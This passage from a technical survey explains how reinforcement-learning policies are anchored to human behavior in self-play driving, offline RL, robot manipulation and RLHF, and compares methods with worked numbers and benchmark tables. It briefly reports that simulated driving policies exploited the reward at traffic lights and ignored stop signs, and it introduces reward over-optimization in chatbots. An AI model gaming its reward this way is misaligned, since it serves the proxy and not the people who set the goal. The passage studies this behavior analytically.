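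Like the policy without an anchor in the other study, GIGAFLOW's cars had an incentive to hurry, and waiting at a long red light could reduce their reward more than running it. The designers limited red lights to 10 seconds during training so that a car with a strong stop-line penalty never gained by running one. They also removed the small penalty for each time step while a car was stationary. After training, the policy waited even at red lights much longer than 10 seconds.

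In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way to GIGAFLOW on a detailed map of a real city, but the policies fell short of GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers traced the gap to specific problems, including cars that exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. An anchor could have reduced such mistakes, but only if the people in its data stopped at those signs and the network received information about the signs and lights. The policy of Cornelisse and colleagues received no information about traffic lights, so its success doesn't show that an anchor can replace the parts of GIGAFLOW's reward that cover them.

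Nobody has compared the two methods under equal conditions. GIGAFLOW drove long routes and trained for up to ten days on eight GPUs, while the anchored policy covered nine-second scenes and trained for 15 hours on one GPU. The anchor saved design work in a simpler task, and GIGAFLOW shows that a program can drive very well in simulation without an anchor. Modeling more varied road users also takes more design work. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards, goals and rules of motion, whereas GIGAFLOW made them all move like vehicles of different sizes.

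### Fewer lapses or new maneuvers?

The strongest objection to anchoring a car to human behavior is that it may prevent the car from driving better than people do. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a simulator for self-play without demonstrations, criticizes the 2024 method for tying behavior to recorded driving instead of letting the cars explore beyond it. The seriousness of this objection depends on how a car would improve on human driving. It could be safer than people by consistently doing what a careful driver does, or by using maneuvers that people hardly ever attempt.

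An anchor penalizes these improvements very differently. Suppose people fail to brake for a stopped car once in 1,000 times, and one policy reduces this to once in 10,000. Suppose another policy swerves 99% of the time in an emergency where people swerve once in 10,000 times. The frequencies are invented, but the divergences follow from the definition.

| Improvement | D(π‖h), usual direction | D(h‖π), as in self-play driving |
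|---|---|---|
| Ten times fewer braking lapses | 0.0007 nats | 0.0014 nats |
| A swerve that people rarely try | 9.1 nats | 4.6 nats |

In either direction, the penalty for the new maneuver is thousands of times larger than the penalty for avoiding lapses. An anchor therefore sacrifices very little safety if most of the possible gain comes from consistency, but it could sacrifice a lot if the gain comes from unusual maneuvers, and the loss would fall in the situations where lives depend on them.

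The data behind an anchor also contains few serious lapses. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km between police-reported crashes in the United States, and about 24,800 km between crashes in a study of San Francisco that used a broader definition. Thirty minutes of driving will almost certainly include no crash. An imitator trained on it may drive badly because it has seen too little data, but not because it has learned human lapses such as looking at a phone. Reinforcement learning can then correct many of the imitator's mistakes. In one case, it turned an anchor with a 37% success rate into a policy that succeeded in 96.8% of scenes.

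GIGAFLOW's safety figures don't show which kind of improvement matters more. Its policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the national distance between police-reported human crashes. But all the surrounding road users were copies of the same policy, with settings that put safety first, so the figure measures how well they drove together. In other tests, the policy used unusual maneuvers, such as briefly entering the oncoming lane to escape a car accelerating toward it from behind. Such a move might save a life or cause a worse crash, and one of the policy's few at-fault collisions on Waymax happened while it was trying to avoid being hit from behind.

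Researchers observed much more ordinary improvements in the anchored cars, which left more space and anticipated other traffic better in both self-play studies. Even in the 200 busy scenes, where some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that the test car had almost no way to avoid them, the anchored policies had fewer at-fault collisions than the unanchored one. If the anchor suppressed any useful emergency maneuvers there, ordinary caution more than made up for the loss.

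## Learning from fixed records: filters and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The driving policies could practice risky maneuvers in a simulator without hurting anyone. Offline reinforcement learning is for tasks where no good simulator exists and real trials are expensive or dangerous. Nearly all its methods keep the learner close to the recorded behavior, because without this restraint the learner usually fails. It is hard to tell how much better the learner could have done, since it can't test behavior that isn't in the record.

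### Why untried actions look too good

Most offline methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterward. Q-learning, the standard way to do this, goes through the recorded steps and moves each estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′. Most of those actions are missing from the record. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for the network's wrong guesses about the values of these missing actions in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

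Even if the guesses are right on average, their maximum is too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth exactly 0, and the network's guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest guess will then average about 1.5. The update carries this excess back to the previous situation, then to the one before it. If the network overrates the best-looking action by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the excess grows to about 9.9. An offline learner cannot correct the estimate by trying the overrated action and getting a disappointing result, as a learner that can act would.

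Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of the same algorithm at the same time on the same data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Only one copy controlled the robot, and the other did much worse in every trial. The offline learner also failed when it was given a million steps recorded from an expert program. It soon chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

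### Three ways to restrain the learner

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an action filter. It applies both when the learner acts and when the program computes the maximum in the update, which keeps most guesses about unfamiliar actions out of the estimates. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave a simpler version for tasks with a finite list of actions. It trains an imitator h and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those that satisfy

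h(a) / max h > τ

where max h is the probability of the most common action. The filter therefore adapts to the situation. With τ at 0.1, an action that people take 4% of the time passes if the most common action has a 20% share, but fails if it has a 90% share. For continuous controls such as motor forces, BCQ draws n candidate actions from a model of the record, adjusts each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

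In the original paper, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the demonstrator when starting from any recorded situation. It can do better by joining good parts of different recorded attempts. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that the program stores a separate value for each situation and action, so it doesn't cover the neural networks used in practice.

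Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers value estimates instead of forbidding actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the quantity that Q-learning minimizes:

α · ( average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the recorded actions )

It pushes down the values of whatever the learner would do and pushes up the values of what the record shows. The two effects cancel if the learner behaves exactly as the record does. With a large enough α, the estimated value of the learner's policy is no higher than its true value, although the estimate for a common recorded action can still be too high. Kumar and colleagues also prove that this has the same effect as subtracting α times the following penalty from the reward:

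Σ π(a) · ( π(a) / h(a) − 1 )

CQL is therefore a distance penalty too, but it penalizes rare actions much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy always takes an action that has probability p in the record, the CQL penalty is 1/p − 1 and the KL penalty is ln(1/p). For an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance, those penalties are 9,999 and about 9.2.

TD3+BC adds an imitation term to TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous controls. For each recorded situation s and action a, Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximize

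λ · Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

where π(s) is the single action that the policy chooses. They set λ to α divided by the average size of Q in the data, so that the balance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, and use an α of 2.5. The squared term is smallest at the average of the recorded actions. If half the drivers in a record pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, it pulls the policy toward the middle.

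| Method | Setting | No anchor | Closest to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Threshold τ | τ = 0 | τ near 1 |
| CQL | Coefficient α | α = 0 | Very large α |
| TD3+BC | Coefficient α | Very large α | α = 0 |

### A rare but excellent action

A filter keeps any action that people took often enough to count, while CQL's results also depend on how often they took it. Suppose a record holds 10,000 attempts at a single decision. People chose action A in 9,900 of them and succeeded half the time. They chose action B in the other 100 and succeeded every time.

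B is 0.0101 times as common as A, so a BCQ filter with τ at 0.005 permits it, and the learner then takes B every time. With τ at 0.05, the filter removes B completely. For CQL, setting the derivative of the penalized reward to zero gives

π(a) = h(a) · [ 1 + ( r(a) − r̄ ) / 2α ]

where r̄ is the average recorded reward, here 0.505. The formula holds as long as no probability becomes negative.

| CQL coefficient α | Chance of taking B |
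|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.0025 | 100% |

With α at 0.1, the learner takes A more than 96% of the time, despite 100 recorded successes for B. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would raise B's share to 60%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help at a fixed α, because the penalty depends on B's share of the record, not on how many times people tried it.

Some forms of pessimism do use the number of attempts. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that subtracts from each estimate a penalty proportional to its uncertainty. If the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of attempts, B's value falls from 1 to 0.9 and A's from 0.5 to 0.49, so B still ranks well above A. Such penalties are harder to compute with neural networks, which have no simple count of similar cases.

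TD3+BC penalizes actions for their distance from the recorded ones rather than for their rarity. If A and B are control settings of 0 and 1, always choosing B rather than A raises the average squared distance from the record by 0.98. At the usual α of 2.5, B's higher value adds about 2.5 to the training objective, which outweighs that penalty, so B is the better choice. But training changes the setting gradually, and if the settings in between have low value, the learner may never get from A to B.

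Real records make it harder to choose how conservative to make a policy, because people agree in some situations and differ in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. The researchers built a maze where the recorded behavior was consistent and correct in the narrow corridors but mostly aimless in the wide rooms. CQL got stuck in the rooms when they tuned it for the best result, and it hit the corridor walls when they made it less conservative.

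Their alternative, ReDS, also lowers the values of poor actions that are common in the record, so the learner is freer to choose a good action that is less common. It solved the maze 80% of the time. In larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 73 and 53 on the two records with the most uneven behavior, compared with 55 and 42 for CQL. On the two records with less uneven behavior, it scored 74 and 45, compared with 73 and 50 for CQL. Two earlier methods that were also meant to permit any recorded action scored zero in all four tests, so designing a method to permit those actions doesn't guarantee that it will work.

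### Scores against the demonstrators

Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a set of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert program. Many of the demonstrators are programs trained by reinforcement learning, but some are people controlling a simulated hand or robot arm. The results below are from Kumar and colleagues. HalfCheetah is a running robot, and the unanchored learner is SAC, a standard online algorithm.

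| Task and source of the record | Unanchored | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert program | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert data mixed | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
| Turning a pen, people | 6.3 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Opening a door, people | 3.9 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Kitchen tasks, people | 15.0 | 33.8 | 43.8 |

Anchoring improved performance in all six rows, most of all for the expert record. An expert repeats a narrow range of good actions, so the learner has to extrapolate to all the others. Random data covers many more actions, so even without anchoring the learner performed far better than the policy that produced the data.

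CQL performed nearly as well as the expert program when it learned only from that program's records. On the human records, it outperformed imitation, but ratios between their scores can mislead. On the door-opening task, CQL scored about 20 times as high as the imitator but reached only a tenth of the expert level.

BCQ's results on Atari video games in 2019 were similar. The demonstrator was a partly trained program that acted at random a fifth of the time in most of its games. BCQ matched or exceeded the level the program reached without random actions, which other offline methods failed to do. Fujimoto and colleagues compared this performance to robust imitation and said merely matching the demonstrator is often unsatisfactory.

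Fujimoto and Gu varied the strength of TD3+BC's imitation term and found almost no difference between α values of 2 and 3. Performance on some tasks fell at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the value estimates dominate. Without the term, performance collapsed except on some of the random records. With α at 2.5, TD3+BC averaged 65 across 15 tasks, compared with 40 for imitation alone.

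### AlphaStar Unplugged: a large test on human games

D4RL tasks are small and have little human data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger test, built from 1.4 million StarCraft II games by players in the top 22%. The games total over 30 years of play. Programs could learn only from these games, but researchers could run matches to measure the programs' strength.

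| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat | 1,000 |
| Imitation | 1,380 |
| Imitation, then refined on wins by top players | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Imitation with a value network and search | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar, after learning by playing | 2,968 |

The best offline program was 198 points above plain imitation, enough to win about 76% of games between them. Imitating better players gave 105 of those points without any reinforcement learning. The best offline program led that stronger imitator by 93 points, enough to win about 63% of games.

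Most of the standard methods did no better than imitation. BCQ beat the built-in opponent in about 83–84% of games, compared with 84% for the imitator, and unconstrained Q-learning never won. Mathieu and colleagues point out that even this many recorded games cover very few of the possible actions. It is easier to estimate how good a situation is than how good every action in it would be.

The methods that worked made a single step of improvement on human play. Offline actor-critic started from a policy trained to imitate humans and raised the probability of recorded actions that led to better results than expected. The researchers estimated the expected results with a value network that they trained on human games and then froze. When they instead kept updating this network to match the changing policy, the program improved at first and then got worse. Search helped when the program used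 it during matches, but training on the search results made the policy collapse to a few actions whose value was overestimated.

AlphaStar was also anchored to human play, so its 1,390-point lead over the best offline program does not measure how much anchoring reduces performance. Unlike the offline program, AlphaStar could play new games and learn from the results. It also used several orders of magnitude more computing power and separate networks for the three races.

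### How much of the loss is ignorance?

A pessimistic learner won't play a move like move 37 if nobody in the record tried it. Weakening the pessimism would only make the learner guess, because the record would be the same whether the move wins or loses. Part of the performance gap between an offline program and the best possible one therefore comes from missing information, and no choice of constraint can remove that part.

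Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, ran an experiment that helps separate the two causes. They trained TD3+BC as usual, then froze its value estimates and continued training the policy on the same record with the imitation term reduced to a fifth of its strength. In a separate test, they let the original program act for 250,000 steps and learn from the results while they gradually halved the imitation term. The "medium" records below come from programs trained to about a third of expert level. The averages also include three records of such programs' training up to that level.

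| Record | Imitation | TD3+BC | Constraint relaxed, same record | Learner allowed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 74.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 52.9 | 56.6 | 100.1 | 93.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 75.3 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 105.5 |
| Average of six records | 41.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 | 91.9 |

For Hopper, the imitation constraint caused almost all of the shortfall. Relaxing it was enough to reach expert level because the record already contained the necessary information. For HalfCheetah, relaxing the constraint added 7 points, while acting in the environment added 26. Across the four records that don't involve Hopper, relaxing the constraint produced about a quarter as much improvement as acting. On records from expert programs, neither change made much difference, except that acting added about 10 points for Walker2d.

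The comparison is imperfect because the program that acted also kept updating its value estimates and had a stronger imitation term than the program that didn't act. Beeson and Montana also found that the result depends on how far they relax the constraint. The best amount is hard to find without testing policies in the environment, which an offline learner can't do. The order of training mattered too. They argue that the value estimates must become accurate near the record before the policy can safely move away from it, so a sweep that keeps each constraint strength fixed throughout training may overstate how much the constraint reduces performance.

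Pessimism can also do harm after the learner starts to act. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that policies trained with CQL often lose much of what they learned offline. Suppose a good action is worth 0.8, but CQL has pushed its estimate down to 0.1. If the learner then tries a mediocre action and gets 0.3, the policy moves toward the mediocre action because 0.3 is higher than 0.1. Cal-QL prevents this by no longer pushing an estimate down once it falls below the average value of the recorded behavior. If that average is 0.5, a result of 0.3 won't move the policy away from the good action.

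Across 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 after it was able to act, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Three of the tasks used only 25 human demonstrations each, plus attempts by an imitator:

| Task with a simulated hand | CQL before and after acting | Cal-QL before and after acting |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 |
| Opening a door | 22 → 88 | 35 → 92 |
| Moving a ball | 6 → 69 | 3 → 98 |

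Moving the ball is the clearest case of ignorance. Both methods almost always failed when trained only on the record, but Cal-QL reached 98 when it started from the same record and then practiced.

Switching off CQL's pessimism as soon as the learner began to act lowered the average score from 42 to 29. But learners can succeed without an offline phase. RLPD, a 2023 method, acts from the beginning and mixes the old record with its own experience. With a similar network design, Cal-QL generally finished at about the same level as RLPD or higher, and it performed better during training. So when practice is possible, a large part of the benefit of offline training is that the learner makes fewer bad attempts.

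As of 2026, the older methods are still in use, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline. Newer work mostly changes how long the restraint lasts. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gradually shrinks its pessimistic adjustment to zero during offline training. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) starts with TD3+BC and drops the imitation term when the learner begins to act.

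Removing the term may not be enough if the value estimates stay too low. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this problem even in methods with no explicit penalty. It suggests that the many mediocre attempts in a record lower the estimates for everything connected to them. To fix this, it keeps the policy learned offline but learns the values from scratch using new experience, which made them more accurate throughout the online phase.

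No single schedule suits every task. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner should stay close to the recorded behavior or the policy trained on it, whichever is stronger, but keep enough freedom to improve. The results agreed strongly with this rule in 45 of their 63 test cases and contradicted it in three.

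## Robot manipulation: going beyond the demonstrations

Once an offline learner can act, it can test its guesses, but on a physical robot every test takes time and may break something. Robotics teams therefore usually start with teleoperation, recording the robot's movements while a person steers it by remote control. They train an imitator on these demonstrations, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The improved robot usually does the same job faster and more reliably, but it rarely finds a new way to do it. Few experiments show how much an anchor affects either result.

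### HIL-SERL: human data without a penalty

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learned to insert a memory card into a motherboard, fit a timing belt with two arms and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. For most tasks, an operator recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and then watched the robot practice, taking over when it got stuck. The robot earned a reward only when an image classifier detected success.

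HIL-SERL uses RLPD, which mixes previously collected data with the learner's own experience. Half of each training batch comes from human demonstrations and corrections, but no penalty or filter keeps the robot close to them. The human data gives the learner examples of what can earn a reward, and the learner can adopt different behavior if it works better.

The baseline was an imitation policy that also received human corrections but only learned to copy them. In most tasks, it had the same number of practice episodes as the method it was compared with, and a similar number of corrections.

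| Task | Success: imitator | Success: HIL-SERL | Time: imitator | Time: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable in place | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

The imitator could already clip the cable 95% of the time, so the main gain on that task was speed. This gain came from discounting, which rewards finishing sooner. An imitator has no such incentive and tends to copy the pace of its demonstrations. The same incentive made the unanchored cars drive too fast, but factory owners usually want shorter cycles.

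Luo and colleagues believe that HIL-SERL did well partly because human demonstrations didn't constrain it. They compared it with three methods that stay closer to the demonstrations. DAPG pulls the robot's actions toward the demonstrated ones, residual RL learns adjustments to an imitator, and IBRL combines an imitator with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. These methods had 200 demonstrations each but no corrections, so the fairest comparison is with a version of HIL-SERL that also had 200 demonstrations and no corrections.

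| Method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Residual RL | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| IBRL | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| HIL-SERL, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL, no human data at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human corrections, HIL-SERL did worse than IBRL at inserting the memory card and worse than DAPG at assembling the dashboard. Much of its lead therefore came from the corrections. The methods also differ in more than how closely they keep the policy to human data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that constraint.

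### Anchors that move with the robot

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, called RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence used to train a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The method starts with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network estimates how many steps remain before the task succeeds. If a recorded action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold, the program labels it positive, and otherwise negative. The model learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with each action's label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label.

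RECAP has no explicit penalty, but it still ties the robot to recorded behavior. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy after one round of training is

π(a) = h(a) · P(positive | a) / P(positive)

where h is the behavior in the record. Because P(positive | a) can't exceed 1, a round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/P(positive). Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. If that share is the same in every situation, the maximum multiplier is 2.5, and a movement with a 1 in 10,000 chance can rise to at most 1 in 4,000. But the record grows to include the robot's own attempts, so the anchor moves after each round and the robot can gradually leave human behavior behind.

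For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team counted only about 10% of the data as positive, which raises the maximum multiplier to 10. They did this because training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. Over two rounds of practice without human corrections, successful folds per hour rose by 50%. The success rate had been close to its maximum from the start, so most of this gain came from faster folding.

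On making espresso and folding more varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model tuned only on demonstrations. In a separate test, the demonstration-tuned robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of practice raised the success rate to 97%, again without corrections.

Designers can also move a trained policy further from the recorded behavior by raising the ratio of positive to ordinary probability to a power. Amin and colleagues found that high powers could make the robot's motions too aggressive, so they used moderate powers.

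*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses an anchor that changes during training. The system starts from an imitator and improves it with clipped updates like those of PPO. During the offline phase, it accepts an update only if a learned model predicts an improvement of at least 5%. After each round, it adds the robot's new attempts to the dataset and retrains the imitator. Lei and colleagues say this retraining anchors the policy to common behavior in the larger dataset.

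Across eight tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.8% for the imitator to 91.8% after offline training and 100% after a short period of online practice. The fastest version of RL-100 also folded boxes in 41.4 seconds, compared with 65.1 seconds for an imitator that used ordinary camera images. Some of that improvement came from faster computation, because RL-100 used 3D point clouds and needed only one pass through its network to choose an action. But the number of control steps also fell from 1,266 to 832, so the robot's movements were more efficient too.

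### Faster than the human operator?

Researchers compare these robots with people less often than with policies trained only to imitate. Lei and colleagues compared their robot with human operators at pushing a T-shaped block into position. In the same amount of time, the robot succeeded 20 times, the expert who had recorded the demonstrations 17 times and a beginner 13 times. In tabletop bowling, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts, while human players succeeded in 14 of 25.

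Luo and colleagues describe HIL-SERL's cycle times as superhuman, but in their main results they compare them with those of a policy trained by imitation. Amin and colleagues measure RECAP's gains against earlier versions of their own model. Neither comparison shows how much faster the robot was than its operators.

Teleoperation also put the operators at a disadvantage. Lei and colleagues point out that it delays both what people see and how the robot responds, which encourages slow, cautious movements. A robot that beats its operator may therefore still be slower than a person working by hand. Keeping a policy close to teleoperated demonstrations can preserve the slowness caused by remote control along with the operator's skill.

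### Pushing a can instead of lifting it

In the clearest example of a robot learning a new method, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained a simulated robot to move a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations, the robot grasped the can, carried it to the pot and put it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can into place instead. The success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, though some of that gain may have come from better grasping.

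Li and colleagues used no action filter, and they removed the KL penalty because it took up memory and might limit exploration. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so completing it by pushing earned as much as completing it by lifting.

Li and colleagues also encouraged the robot to try unlikely actions by raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.6, which raises each probability to the power 1/1.6 before normalizing. If the robot has only two possible actions and one has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the higher temperature raises that chance to about 1 in 320. They also let the probability of a successful action rise by up to 28% per update instead of 20%. On a set of long tasks, the higher temperature improved success by about 15 percentage points and the looser limit by about 10. These tests show that exploration helped, but not how a KL penalty would have changed the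 results.

The new behavior could have emerged even with a penalty. Suppose the imitator pushes the can in one attempt out of 1,000, and pushing succeeds 30 percentage points more often than lifting. The learner would then push at least half the time if β were below 0.30/ln(1,000), or about 0.043, by the same calculation as for move 37. An action filter would have blocked pushing only if one of the movements involved fell below the threshold, and many of those movements might also occur while reaching for the can.

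Whether pushing is better also depends on what the owner wants. Pushing may be fine for a sealed can on a clear table but not for an open one that could spill. A reward based only on whether the can reached the pot would be the same in both cases.

Most of the other improvements described here came from performing a demonstrated task faster or with fewer mistakes, but HIL-SERL's robot also showed new behavior. It sometimes lifted a dashboard panel that had jammed and tried again, or released a badly held USB connector and grasped it again. Luo and colleagues attribute these recoveries to the robot's own exploration. But operators also corrected its mistakes during training, so they may have shown it similar recoveries.

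### A constraint that depends on the operator's consistency

A robot may benefit from imitating people closely in some parts of a task but not in others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Operators pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements vary near the hook, where the task requires more precision. Zhao and colleagues treat this variation as a sign that the human actions there are less reliable.

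Their method, SiLRI, trains a network on the demonstrations and corrections to estimate the average human action h(s) in each situation s and its standard deviation σ(s). The policy then learns to minimize

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

As in TD3+BC, the policy balances estimated value against imitation, but here another network sets the weight λ(s) separately for each situation. The weight rises when

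‖π(s) − h(s)‖² > 6σ(s) + 0.1

and otherwise falls toward zero. The robot has six movement controls, each ranging from −1 to 1. If σ is 0.05, the robot can differ from the average human action by about 0.26 on every control before the weight starts to rise. If σ is 0.3, it can differ by about 0.56.

Consistency is an imperfect guide to quality. Operators may all be slow in the same way, and the constraint would then keep the robot slow too. They may also vary because several methods work equally well, in which case imitating any one of them would be fine.

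Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with three other methods after equal training time. ConRFT, like SiLRI, adds an imitation term to reinforcement learning, but it fixes that term's weight at 0.5. Each figure below comes from 15 trials.

| Method | Closing a bin | Pushing a T-shaped block | Hanging a knot | Picking up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with corrections | 93% | 53% | 53% | 87% |
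| HIL-SERL | 93% | 27% | 0% | 47% |
| ConRFT | 100% | 47% | 0% | 87% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 67% | 100% | 87% |

HIL-SERL did much worse in tests by Zhao and colleagues than in its original study. They let the robot rotate freely and moved objects by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, so the robot had far more possibilities to explore. HIL-SERL may have needed no anchor to human behavior in the original tasks partly because its designers had already restricted the robot's movements.

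SiLRI also took fewer steps to close the bin and insert a USB connector than the operators averaged across 20 successful demonstrations of each task.

The most direct evidence about anchoring is a test in which Zhao and colleagues changed parts of SiLRI while it learned to close the bin:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Fast start and consistently high success |
| No imitation term | Similar success, about 13 minutes later |
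| Fixed weight of 0.5 | Fast start, then a decline |
| No reinforcement learning term | Much lower success |

The adjustable constraint saved time without reducing the final success rate. The fixed constraint also helped at first, but the robot got worse as the operator added more flawed corrections. Beeson and Montana similarly got better results with TD3+BC when the constraint loosened during training.

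This test covers only one task, and even the version without an imitation term still learned from human corrections in its training data. The test also doesn't show that the constraint has to vary by situation. SiLRI's average weight was often above 1 early in training and could fall later, so some or all of its advantage over the fixed weight may have come from loosening the constraint over time. Testing a single weight that gradually decreases would separate this effect from that of varying the weight by situation.

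The comparisons for HIL-SERL, RECAP, RL-100 and SimpleVLA-RL are less informative about anchoring, because none of them removes a lasting anchor while keeping the rest of the learner the same. They mainly show that reinforcement learning improves on imitation. *ReF-HIL* (2026) continues work on constraints based on human corrections by shaping the robot's value estimates around human actions. It was tested against SiLRI and HIL-SERL on five physical tasks.

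### The price of exploration on a real robot

Physical robots can't practice nearly as much as simulated ones. The self-play driving policies had the equivalent of about 63 years of experience, while Lei and colleagues' robots practiced for 85 hours across all eight tasks, making about 7,000 attempts. The robots also had 12.5 hours of human demonstrations. People had to reset the equipment and judge most of the results. Lei and colleagues did most of the training offline because online practice required the most resources.

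Limited practice restricts what a robot can discover, even without an anchor. RL-100 had about 1,000 practice attempts per task. If an imitator uses a strategy once in 10,000 attempts, the strategy has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000. At RL-100's average of 44 seconds per attempt, 10,000 attempts would take one robot about 120 hours. The lack of new methods on physical robots may therefore be due more to limited practice than to anchoring. Simulation makes such discoveries easier, and Li and colleagues found that policies trained in simulation also improved performance on real robots.

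Exploration also causes damage and wear, especially when the robot tries unfamiliar movements. HIL-SERL uses a low-level controller to keep contact forces safe while the robot explores. Zhao and colleagues limit how far their robot can move. Lei and colleagues did not test their fastest policy on one orange-juicing task because it could change position suddenly in a tight space. These restrictions can also rule out useful actions, but they target dangerous movements directly, whereas an anchor discourages any movement that people rarely make.

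An anchor may therefore be worthwhile during training even if it doesn't improve the final policy, because it can prevent breakages that success rates and cycle times don't measure. The acceptable risk depends on how often the robot will repeat the task. HIL-SERL took 1.5 hours to learn to insert a memory card, didn't damage the motherboard in the process, and then inserted the card 3.5 seconds faster than the imitator. Over 10,000 insertions, that saves almost 10 hours, which could justify replacing a few damaged parts. If the robot will do a job only a few times, a single broken part could cost more than the extra speed is worth.

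## Chatbots trained on human preferences: the KL penalty and reward over-optimization

No sensor can confirm that a chatbot's answer is helpful the way a camera can confirm that a robot has put a memory card in its slot, so RLHF relies on a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Those predictions are reliable mainly for answers like the ones people compared, and the KL penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to those. Whether the penalty helps or hurts depends largely on how inaccurate the reward model is for other kinds of answers.

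### How human rankings become a reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the three steps that became typical of RLHF and used them to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO on another 31,000 prompts to raise the imitator's score on the reward model, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original imitator, which serves as the anchor.

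The reward model gives each answer a number r. Under the usual assumption, the chance that a person prefers answer x to answer y is

1 / (1 + exp( r(y) − r(x) ))

so a lead of one point means that people prefer x about 73% of the time.

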